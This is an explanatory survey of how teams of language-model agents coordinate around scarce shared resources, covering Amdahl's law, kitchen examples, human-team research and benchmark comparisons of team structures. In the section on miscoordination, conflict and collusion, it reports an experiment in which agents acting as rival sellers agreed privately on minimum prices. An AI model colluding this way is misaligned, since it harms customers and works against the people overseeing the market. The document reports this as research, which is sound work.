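# Coordination under shared bottlenecks in multi-agent AI systems

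## Agent teams and the resources they share

A group faces a shared bottleneck when several members need the same scarce resource and its capacity limits what the whole group can get done. Offices and factories have long had such resources, and teams of AI agents now have them too, such as a test machine, a calendar, a computing budget or a person who must approve the work. An agent here means a language model that runs in a loop, uses software tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. A multi-agent system is any setting in which two or more agents act in the same environment, whether or not they can communicate.

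In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built a small scenario in which four people each have a buggy change to the same codebase, and each asks a separate agent to fix the change and merge it before a release freeze. The agents can communicate by commenting on the changes, but they share one or two test machines, too few to get every change through in time. Some changes are worth more to the release than others, so the best plan merges the most valuable ones first and lets something miss the deadline. Averaged over three versions of the scenario, teams achieved 81% of the value of the best feasible plan with Claude Opus 5 and 78% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent handling all four requests achieved 92% with Opus 5 and 93% with Sonnet 5. The teams' shortfall probably comes from coordination, because the experimenters chose work that one agent could manage. The merge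 order also suggests this, since the single agent almost always merged by value and the teams mostly did not.

### Agents, orchestrators and peers

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalize the agent's loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step t, the agent has a history hₜ, which begins with the task description. The model reads hₜ and picks an action aₜ, usually a tool call. The environment returns a result oₜ, and the software appends the action and result to the history, giving hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ).

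That history has a maximum length. Models read and write text in tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of words, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. When the history outgrows the window, it has to be shortened, which Kim and colleagues do by truncating it. Each agent in a team has its own window. An agent working alone has everything it has done in one record, until the record gets too long. In a team, however, one agent's discovery reaches another only if someone writes it into a message or a file, normally in shortened form.

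An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and delegates them to other agents, called subagents, which report back to it. In a peer-to-peer team, agents message each other and none is in charge. Kim and colleagues compare four team structures that differ in which agents can message each other.

| Structure | Who exchanges messages | How the parts become one result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator and never contacts the others | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them |
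| Centralised | The orchestrator and each subagent | The orchestrator divides the work, checks it and combines it |
| Decentralised (peer-to-peer) | Every agent and every other agent | The agents debate in rounds and settle on a consensus |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each subagent, with some messages between subagents | The orchestrator combines work that the subagents have already discussed |

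An orchestrator needs ten channels to communicate with ten subagents, while ten peers need 45, one for each pair. However, everything in the centralised structure passes through the orchestrator, which can itself become the bottleneck.

Commercial tools offer several of these arrangements. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent has its own context window and returns its result to the agent that called it, so the structure is centralised. One bundled command splits a large code change among 5 to 30 subagents, each with a separate working copy of the code. Claude Code also has "agent teams", whose members message each other directly and claim jobs from a shared task list. These teams still have a lead, so they count as hybrid. Anthropic labels them experimental and leaves them off by default.

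In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other office work, had three or more agents running at once at some point in a week. In the week they studied in June 2026, 67.4% of outside users on organisational accounts and 63.9% of those on personal accounts never ran two at once. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. These figures count agents running side by side in largely separate threads, which need not work as a team but do share the person who has to check their work.

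In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post from the software company Cursor, Lin describes hundreds of agents building a web browser in one codebase. They ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

### Three kinds of scarce resource

Agents can share a plentiful resource without trouble. When a resource is scarce, the problems that arise depend on what kind of resource it is.

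A lock lets only one holder use a resource at a time, and the others must wait until the holder releases it. Cursor used one in its early attempts at large agent teams. Agents of equal status divided up the work through a shared file, where they checked what the others were doing, claimed tasks and updated their status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor required them to lock the file first. Some agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it, and others edited the file without taking it at all. Lin reports that even when the locking worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. The bottleneck was permission to edit the file, although each edit should take only moments.

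Cursor then dropped the lock. Agents could read the file freely, and a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the team still had a second problem. With nobody in charge, agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. Cursor solved most of the trouble by splitting the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry out their own task without consulting other workers.

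A queue forms in front of a resource that can process only so many jobs an hour. Suppose a test machine needs 20 minutes per run and the release freezes in two hours, which leaves time for six runs. If four agents each have a change that needs two runs, at most three of the changes can get through. The agents can still affect which runs happen and whether the machine stands idle, and idle time can't be recovered. They can also overload the system by requesting a turn too often. In one run of an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117.

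When agents queue for a test machine, each turn ends when the job finishes, whereas a lock stays closed until its holder releases it. The same machine becomes a lock if an agent reserves it and keeps the reservation while working out why a test failed.

A group can use up some shared resources. When agents share a fixed budget, such as a night's allowance of tokens, any tokens one agent uses are unavailable to the rest. Unlike machine time, unused tokens remain available until the deadline, so waiting does less harm and using them on unimportant work early does more. If an agent runs out halfway through a job, the tokens it has already used may be wasted. A renewable stock, such as a fishery, grows back if the group leaves enough of it and can collapse if the group takes too much. Fixed budgets and renewable stocks are both common-pool resources, meaning that many can draw on them and each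 withdrawal leaves less for the others.

Many real resources combine these features. Each slot in a clinic's calendar has one holder, and the clinic can also run out of slots for the week. It still helps to know which feature is causing a problem, because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a time limit on holding will free a stuck lock but won't fix an overspent budget.

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to buy more of the resource. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), the announcement of a talk by two engineering heads at Cursor, describes coding agents that compete for the resources of one developer's machine, which limits them to one or two tasks at a time. Cursor gave each agent its own virtual machine, a software-simulated computer, and these agents now produce more than 30% of the code changes that the company merges internally. But the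 changes still have to fit together in one codebase, and anyone who reviews them now has a longer queue.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A team can do badly at a bottleneck because its members fail to coordinate or because they have different goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two kinds of failure and adds a third.

They define miscoordination as a failure by agents with a clear common objective to align their behaviour to achieve it. They demonstrated it with two models that shared the goal of clearing the road for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on American driving conventions and had learned to pull over to the right, while the other had been trained on Indian conventions and had learned to pull over to the left. Either convention would have worked if both models had followed it, but together they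 failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a setting where objectives partly overlap and partly compete. In such an outcome, at least one party could do better without any other doing worse. Their examples range from war to the depletion of a common natural resource. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, agents acting as rival sellers had a private channel and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

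The four agents with too few test machines fit this scheme awkwardly. Each acts for a different person who wants their own change merged. Hammond and colleagues would not call that a common objective, because two agents that each want the same thing for themselves have opposed interests, even though their wishes are symmetrical. The situation also need not be conflict under the strict definition. If the team merges a minor change and leaves out an important one, the release suffers, but replacing the minor change would hurt the person who wanted it. The outcome can therefore be on the Pareto frontier and still be poor for the group.

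Hammond and colleagues allow that agents can miscoordinate when they have a substantial common interest but not identical goals, and miscoordination in this wider sense is the main subject here. It includes agents that one person assigns to the same job, and agents working for different people whose requests allow a sensible compromise. Conflict arises when a group depletes a shared reserve or when users' wishes are incompatible.

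Views differ on how long miscoordination will remain a problem. Hammond and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that better models, able to communicate and reason about each other, would tend to solve it, but they did not expect the same for conflict or collusion. A year and a half later, Anthropic concluded that coordination does not emerge by itself from more intelligent models. The test-machine result supports Anthropic's view for now, at least if miscoordination is taken in its wider sense. Those teams ran on 2026 models and had a channel for communicating, yet they finished 11 and 15 percentage points behind a single agent.

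### Borrowing from research on human teams

Researchers have long studied the same difficulties in human groups. Work on the division of labour covers how much a group gains from splitting a job when one step cannot be split. Research on transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of which member knows what, covers how a question reaches the person who can answer it. A third literature covers when users exhaust commons such as fisheries and pastures, and when they manage to restrain themselves. Kim and colleagues note that the effectiveness of human teams depends on their composition, how their members differ and how they coordinate, and that comparable knowledge about artificial agents is lacking.

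Testing whether the human findings apply to AI agents first requires giving the team and its comparison the same task. In another Anthropic experiment, the tasks differed. A group of 45 agents with a common forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, while other agents searched separately. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many per token. But the separate agents were told to look only in each project's core code, and roughly half of the group's finds were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods performed about equally well. To avoid such mismatches, Kim and colleagues hold prompts, tools and computing budget constant, and give the single agent extra rounds of reasoning to make up for the team's parallel work.

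The single-agent comparison helps check whether a team failed because the task was too hard for the model. If one agent with all the requests succeeds where the team fails, difficulty is a poor explanation. The comparison does not fully isolate the cause, because the single agent also has all the information in one context window. A team divides both information and control among its agents, either of which can hurt its performance.

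A fair test also needs a known best outcome. When there are too few test machines to get every change merged, a team that merges three out of four might have done as well as possible or might have left out the most important one. Paliskara and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they scored each team against the best feasible plan.

Some findings about people may not hold for agents, because the two behave differently. Copies of one model tend to behave alike. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. People vary in habit and timing, which spreads out some of their demand for a shared resource without any planning, whereas identical agents may all request it at once. Hammond and colleagues point out that this similarity might also help, because a model may be better able to predict a system built from the same base.

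Agents also often start without a shared history. Members of a human team that has worked together for a year know who is careful and who is quick, and they have reputations to protect. A new member of a Claude Code agent team receives the project's general instructions and an opening message from the lead, but none of the lead's earlier conversation. This is partly a design choice, since Claude Code can also start a "forked" subagent that inherits the full conversation and therefore starts out even more like its parent.

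## How a bottleneck limits the gain from dividing work

Adding workers to a job speeds up only the parts they can do at the same time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967, and the formula now called Amdahl's law gives the expected speed-up from a larger team. The formula depends only on the structure of the job, so it applies to cooks and AI agents as well as processors.

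Suppose one worker would finish the job in one unit of time. N workers can split a fraction p of the work evenly, but only one of them can do the remaining 1 − p while the others wait. The team then needs (1 − p) + p/N units of time. Its speed-up S is the time for one worker divided by the time for the team:

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a ten-hour software job consists of two hours of design, which one agent has to finish before anyone can write code, and eight hours of coding that can be divided evenly among agents. The share of the work that can be divided, p, is 0.8. Four agents finish in four hours, two for design and two for coding, which is a speed-up of 2.5. Sixteen agents finish in two and a half hours, a speed-up of 4. No team can finish in less than the two hours of design, so the speed-up never exceeds 5, or 1/(1 − p) in general.

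With sixteen agents, fifteen spend two of the job's 2.5 hours waiting for the design. At that size, shortening the design helps more than adding agents. Halving the design time would cut the job to 1.5 hours, while doubling the team to 32 would cut it only to 2.25 hours.

### A kitchen with one stove

Amdahl's law has two kinds of work, one that a single worker must do and one that any number can share. Many real resources fall in between, such as two test machines among ten agents. To cover these, divide the job into subtasks. Let fᵢ be subtask i's share of the total work and Cᵢ its capacity, the largest number of workers who can do it at once. If the team finishes one subtask before starting the next, subtask i takes fᵢ / min(N, Cᵢ), and the speed-up is

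S = 1 / Σᵢ (fᵢ / min(N, Cᵢ))

With two subtasks, one of capacity 1 and the other of unlimited capacity, this is Amdahl's law again.

Suppose four cooks share one stove, and half of the work is preparation while the other half happens at the stove. If they work in phases, all four first prepare the food together, which takes 0.5/4 = 0.125 of the time one cook would need for the whole job. Then one cooks while the other three wait, which takes another 0.5. The total is 0.625, so the speed-up is 1/0.625 = 1.6.

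They can do better if one cook stays at the stove from the start and the other three keep it supplied. The stove work still takes 0.5, but the preparation now happens at the same time, so the speed-up is 2. This is the maximum, because the stove work can't take less than 0.5 on one stove. In general, no schedule can give a speed-up greater than the smaller of N and the lowest value of Cᵢ/fᵢ. The table gives both speed-ups for several kitchens in which half of the work is at the stove.

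| Cooks | Stoves | Speed-up in phases | Speed-up with the stoves always busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Two cooks who keep one stove in constant use produce more than eight who work in phases, and adding a third and fourth cook to those two doesn't increase output. A second stove would double the output of four cooks, but a fourth stove would add nothing, because two cooks at the stoves and two preparing food already reach the maximum output.

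To get the figure of 2, we assume that the cooks are equally fast, that talking and handing over food take no time, that somebody has to stand at the stove while it is on, and that there is something to cook from the beginning. If the job consists of ten equal dishes, the stove is idle while the cooks prepare the first ones, and the speed-up is 1.82. If it is a single dish that needs all its preparation first, the cooks can't prepare and cook at the same time, and the speed-up is back to 1.6.

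The specialist is also not strictly necessary. The gain comes from keeping the stove busy, and cooks taking turns would do just as well if they never left it idle. A permanent role is a simple way to avoid idle time, since nobody has to work out whose turn it is.

The test machine in the previous section limits the gain in the same way, since extra agents can't shorten its runs. Because the machine runs unattended, the team doesn't need a specialist tester, but it does need to have the next change ready when a run ends.

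### Amdahl's law in teams of language models

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team consisted of copies of one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams wrote a mathematics library, analysed simulated data or produced code for an image, and each job had twenty subtasks. The experimenters varied how many subtasks had to wait for others, setting p to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2, and assigned the subtasks to agents in advance to minimise coordination.

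For five agents, the law limits the speed-up to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 in these three conditions. The measured speed-ups followed the same order, and the jobs with the most dependencies gained almost nothing from extra agents. On the most parallel jobs, the typical speed-up across team sizes was 2.19, significantly below the law's limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, and the speed-up for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was not significantly below the limit.

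The kitchen example suggests that the curve isn't quite the upper bound that Mieczkowski and colleagues take it to be. In the middle condition, ten subtasks form a chain and the other ten are independent. One agent could work through the chain while another did the independent subtasks, and if all the subtasks took equally long, two agents would finish in half the time one would need. Amdahl's law gives two agents a speed-up of only 1.33, because it assumes that only one agent works during the serial part. The true limit is therefore above the curve, and teams that fell below the curve were further from their best possible result than the comparison implies.

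The experiment still shows that the structure of a job limits agents much as it limits processors, but the dependencies in the experiment were fixed and known in advance. An agent working on a real codebase often discovers only halfway through that its part depends on someone else's, so nobody can calculate p beforehand.

### When teams should specialise

The kitchen example also suggests when a team should divide its work into roles. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization* (2025) compares specialists, who each do one part of the job, with generalists, who each do all of it.

 

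The paper adapts Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster generalist agents would finish a task by working in parallel. If the estimated speedup is high, they should stay generalists. If bottlenecks keep it low, specialized roles become more attractive.

Assigning roles can slow work down when there is no bottleneck. Suppose two cooks each have a stove, and cooking makes up 70% of the work. If each makes whole meals, the speed-up is 2. If one only cooks and the other only prepares, the job takes 70% of the time one cook would need alone, and the speed-up falls to 1.43, because the cook who prepares runs out of things to do.

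The paper's main tests used Overcooked, a video-game kitchen in which two agents fetch ingredients, cook soup in pots and serve it. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. They learned by trial and error over ten million time steps of playing together, with no assigned roles. A specialisation score compared how each agent divided its actions among the subtasks, from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no subtasks in common).

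The first experiment covered 3,200 kitchens with different layouts, equipment and recipes. Pairs specialised more with one pot (an average score of 0.77) than with two (0.57), and more in kitchens with many narrow passages (0.86) than with few (0.61). The total number of workstations made no significant difference, which fits the theory if pots were scarce and bowls were not.

Across these kitchens, specialisation tended to be lower where the predicted benefit of working as generalists was higher (correlation −0.49). The prediction also sorted pairs into specialists and generalists with 74% accuracy, but guessing "specialist" every time would have done about as well because about 75% of the pairs were specialists.

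A smaller experiment gives better evidence. It kept the kitchen size fixed and varied the dividers, the number of pots and the recipe. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the accuracy rose to 91%, although only 58% of the pairs were specialists. The average specialisation score was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. In both experiments, the analysis kept only the best pair from several training attempts in each kitchen, so the results describe what successful pairs do more than what training usually produces.

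The agents also specialised when they shouldn't have. In another experiment, the kitchens grew larger, but the best strategy for making a three-onion soup was still for both agents to do every task. Between the smallest kitchen and the largest, their average specialisation score rose from 0.31 to 0.75 and their average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. A narrow role is probably easier to learn when there is more space to explore. When the experimenters enlarged the kitchen without giving the agents more room to explore, rewards still tended to fall, but specialisation did not rise significantly.

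Clear roles in a team are weak evidence that the roles are efficient. They may be a good response to a bottleneck, or the agents may have settled for a division of work that was easier to learn.

*Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (Mieczkowski et al., 2026) extends the comparison to people. Its principle is that the structure of the problem alone determines which strategy can be more efficient, by setting how much work can proceed at once. In seven large experiments, this principle explained the behaviour of both pairs of people and pairs of trained agents. The human pairs closely matched the predicted effects of bottlenecks, even though the tasks were new to them, and the trained agents independently arrived at similar solutions.

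Some of the differences between the trained agents and the human pairs came from biases in the training algorithms. Others arose because the agents occasionally got around a bottleneck through precise timing that the human pairs could not manage. We would expect this from the kitchen example, since a team with good enough timing can keep a stove busy without assigning anyone to it permanently.

These findings don't establish how language-model agents would behave. Such agents usually haven't practised together for millions of steps, so they probably can't rely on precise timing, and fixed roles may help them more. But designers often give them roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer without checking whether the work has a bottleneck. If it has none, the roles may only leave some agents idle.

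### Bottlenecks, coordination and effort

Both formulas assume that everyone works at full effort and that coordination takes no time or resources. Much of the older research on groups is about what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses. Potential productivity is the most the group could achieve, given its members' abilities and the demands of the task. Process losses come from poor coordination or poor motivation.

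In Steiner's terms, a bottleneck lowers a group's potential and is not itself a process loss. Four cooks with one stove have a potential speed-up of 2, so if they achieve 1.6, their process loss is 0.4. The gap between 2 and 4 is due to the single stove, so better teamwork cannot close it. The best feasible plan for the test machines was likewise a potential in this sense.

Steiner's equation alone doesn't show how much of a loss is due to motivation. In the classic example, the French engineer Max Ringelmann had men pull on a rope, and eight men together pulled with about half the sum of their individual forces. There was no bottleneck, since all eight could pull at once, but they may have pulled at slightly different moments or tried less hard.

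Latané, Williams and Harkins separated these explanations in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979). They asked people to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones, so that they couldn't tell whether others were shouting. People who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them produced 74% of the sound they made alone. They had nobody to coordinate with, so this loss must be due to reduced effort. In real groups of six, each person produced only 36% of the sound they made alone. The further loss came from shouting together, for example because the sounds interfered.

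A similar experiment would be easy to run on AI agents. Researchers could tell an agent working alone that it has three teammates and see whether it does less work.

Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three people have four months to do twelve person-months of work, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them while the other two continue the work. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people to do in the last month. Brooks adds that dividing the work again among five people creates further work.

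Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up levels off as a team grows but never falls. It can fall if coordination also takes time. Suppose again that 80% of the work can be divided (p = 0.8), and that each member adds coordination time equal to 1.25% of the original working time. A team of N members then takes 0.2 + 0.8/N + 0.0125N of the original time. The speed-up peaks at 2.5 with eight members, and with sixteen it drops to 2.22, the same as with four.

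Brooks's law is a manager's generalisation from experience, so it can't show how large this overhead is or rule out that people on late projects also slow down because they are tired and discouraged. But the mechanism in his example would slow a project even if everyone worked just as hard. Something similar happens in agent teams. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let agents choose their own subtasks, the median speed-up was 0.88, compared with 1.36 when subtasks were assigned. A figure below 1 means the team was slower than a single agent, which no value of p can explain.

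An orchestrator doesn't always help a team of agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), teams with an orchestrator did worse than teams without one on three tasks, because the workers had to wait for the orchestrator.

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Becker and Murphy argue that coordination costs are often a stronger limit on specialisation than the size of the market, which was Adam Smith's explanation. In their model, a team of n people divides a set of tasks that are all needed to make the product. A larger team lets each member concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output per person, B(n), but it also raises the coordination cost per person, C(n). The team is at its best size when adding another member would raise both by the same amount, or B′(n) = C′(n).

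Suppose B(n) = 12√n and C(n) = 2n. The best team then has nine members, each producing 36 − 18 = 18 units after costs, compared with 16 per person in teams of four or sixteen. If the coordination cost halves to n, the best team size rises to 36, so a modest improvement in communication could justify a much larger team.

In Becker and Murphy's model, workers specialise because concentrating on a task makes them better at it, whereas the cook at the stove in the kitchen example need not be any better at cooking than the others. The model also has no limit on capacity, and a larger team would always be better if coordination were free. Its coordination costs include conflicts of interest between workers and employers as well as breakdowns in communication, so it can't be used to separate coordination from motivation.

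Mao, Mason, Suri and Watts measured both effort and collaboration in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016). They recruited people online into 47 teams of 1 to 32 members, who mapped typhoon damage using messages that people had posted during the storm. Individuals in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose easier and less productive subtasks. But they collaborated more as the teams grew, and the largest teams outperformed the same number of people working independently.

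The task was fairly easy to divide, since many people could read and sort different messages at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that effort can fall without a tight bottleneck, and that collaboration can more than make up for the drop. It provides little evidence about what would happen if only one person at a time could edit the map. The 47 teams were also spread over too wide a range of sizes to locate the best team size precisely.

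Cursor's leaderless agents made a similar choice when they avoided the hard problems. This suggests that agent teams can lose output through what their members choose to work on, even though agents don't get bored or tired as people do. When an agent team falls short of its potential at a bottleneck, it may have handled the scarce resource badly, or each agent may have left the most valuable work to the others.

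## What coordination costs teams of AI agents

In a team of language models, the coordination work per member grows with the number of agents that talk to each other and with the length of what they write. In the earlier example of a team that slows down as it grows, each member added a fixed amount of coordination time. Language model agents can also read only a limited amount of text.

### Channels, messages and context windows

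If every agent can message every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 channels, so four agents have 6 and sixteen have 120. Agents rarely use all of them, and the work of coordinating grows more slowly than the number of channels. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns a team takes, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response, to the formula 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724. Under this formula, doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. An agent working alone takes 7.2 turns, while the formula gives about 157 for a team of ten. The ten-agent figure is an extrapolation, since the teams in the main experiments had at most four agents.

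An orchestrator needs only one channel per subagent, but it has to read the reports they send. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) gives the limit as Nm ≤ W, where N is the number of reports, m the length of each and W the size of the orchestrator's context window. With reports of 8,000 tokens and a window of 200,000, the orchestrator can read at most 25 reports, which leaves no room for the task description or its own reasoning. If it keeps 40,000 tokens free, it can read 20. Earlier reports also stay in its history, so ten subagents that each report three times send 240,000 tokens in total, which is more than the window can hold.

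If the team shortens its reports to 2,000 tokens each, a hundred fit in the window, but each subagent has a quarter of the space to explain what it found. The team can also add a layer of team leads. If 25 leads each read 25 reports, the team can have 625 workers. Each lead then has to reduce 200,000 tokens to 8,000, so on average only 320 tokens per worker reach the agent at the top.

Liu and colleagues work out when such a hierarchy loses more than it gains. In their simplest case, agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each group passes its majority vote upwards. Suppose the groups have three members, each member is right slightly more often than chance, and their errors are independent. A majority vote then multiplies the small edge over chance by 1.5. But if the next level misreads a fraction ε of the votes it receives, those misreadings multiply the edge by 1 − 2ε. When more than one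 vote in six is misread, the edge shrinks at every level, and a tall hierarchy is about as accurate as a coin toss.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more copies to a vote doesn't correct these. If the agents are estimating a number and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 25 estimates still leaves 23% of one agent's squared error, and no number of agents would bring it below 20%. Liu and colleagues tested their theory only in synthetic simulations, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how a real team would perform.

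A message can lose information even when it fits. Let C be everything in an agent's context, M the message it writes and Y the correct answer. The agent writes M from C, so M can't contain more information about Y than C does (I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)). *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this inequality to argue that one agent with the full context can in principle do at least as well as a team that works from messages, because the single agent could write the same messages and ignore everything else.

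Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, though, so messages can help. According to *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent that receives the full context has to find what is relevant in it, while a short message can direct the agent straight to the relevant fact but can also leave that fact out. Delivering fewer tokens can also mean that the recipient needs more computation to use them, according to *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026).

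Two messages of the same length can also leave the orchestrator with very different amounts of work. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, give the example of a service centre that can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the twelfth. A subagent reads a record of providers and may send back a single yes or no. If it reports whether one particular provider is free, a yes completes the plan, but after a no the orchestrator still knows nothing about the others. If it reports whether any provider is free, a yes doesn't name one, but the orchestrator knows it can find one by opening the record. Both reports are accurate, and which is better depends on how much work it takes to go back to the record.

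### Five structures on six benchmarks

In a study first released in December 2025, Kim and colleagues measured these costs across 260 configurations. They tested a single agent and the four team structures (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are for 2025 models. Every structure had an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

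The table compares the success of two of the structures with that of a single agent. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
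| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The finance questions divide well because one subagent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, an agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the object, and each step depends on the one before. The centralised teams gave the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Amdahl's law implies that a team gains nothing on such a job, but these teams did worse than a single agent because they used part of their budget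 on messages about steps that needed no discussion.

Averaged over all six benchmarks, no team structure did much better than a single agent, and all of them took more turns.

| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Overhead | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
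| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

The overhead figures correspond to the extra turns. With a total of 4,800 reasoning tokens, a single agent has about 670 per turn and a hybrid team has about 110, so the team can do little reasoning in each turn.

Kim and colleagues also report that single agents achieved about five times as many successes per token as hybrid teams. Since the two had nearly the same success rate, the hybrid teams must have used almost five times as many tokens. Perhaps the matched budget covers only reasoning and leaves out messages between agents. If so, the comparison favours the teams.

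The figure of 17.2 for independent teams is their trace-level error amplification, an estimate, from the tokens in the agents' traces, of how much extra work arises when errors pass from one agent to another. It is not a ratio of failure rates. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Error amplification is lower in a centralised team, probably because the orchestrator checks the subagents' work before combining it, a check the independent teams lacked.

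But the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results provides little evidence that error amplification explains success. Neither the amplification measure (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) was significant, although its interaction with single-agent accuracy was (p = 0.022). Each structure also has one amplification value for all six benchmarks, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of errors from other differences between structures.

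The regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit. The measures of coordination added very little, since a simpler version that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The full regression was better at ranking structures and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the ones used in the fit, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on a new benchmark are much harder to predict.

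### The 45% threshold

The study is best known for the rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance when a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This is because the team has less room to improve but still has to coordinate.

The 45% figure comes from two coefficients in the regression. At average single-agent accuracy, adding agents has an effect of 0.040, and this effect falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation above the average. It therefore reaches zero at 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average, or about 45% accuracy. However, the first coefficient has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true value could be far from 45%. The second coefficient was no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. Single-agent accuracy remained significant, but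 this shows only that teams also tend to do well on tasks that a single agent does well.

In a direct check, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best of the four team structures would beat a single agent. Each case was one model on one benchmark, with only 20 tasks. The rule works less well for a designer who has already chosen a structure. On Terminal-Bench, centralised teams did worse than a single agent even though the single agent was well below the threshold. On WorkBench, decentralised teams beat the single agent by 5.6% even though the single agent was well above it.

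In small samples, chance alone would also make teams appear to gain less where single agents score higher. If a single agent gets lucky on its 20 tasks, its measured accuracy goes up and the team's apparent gain over it goes down. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, avoided this problem by measuring each model's capability on different kinds of tasks from those used to measure the gain.

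Their October 2026 study is the closest thing here to a rerun. They simulated about 7,950 conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers, using six smaller models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They compared a single agent with a centralised team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser, and limited the tokens that the team could write. In the main analysis, the teams' success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). The 45% rule predicted that teams would do better in two cases, but they did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, teams at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times its median number of tokens.

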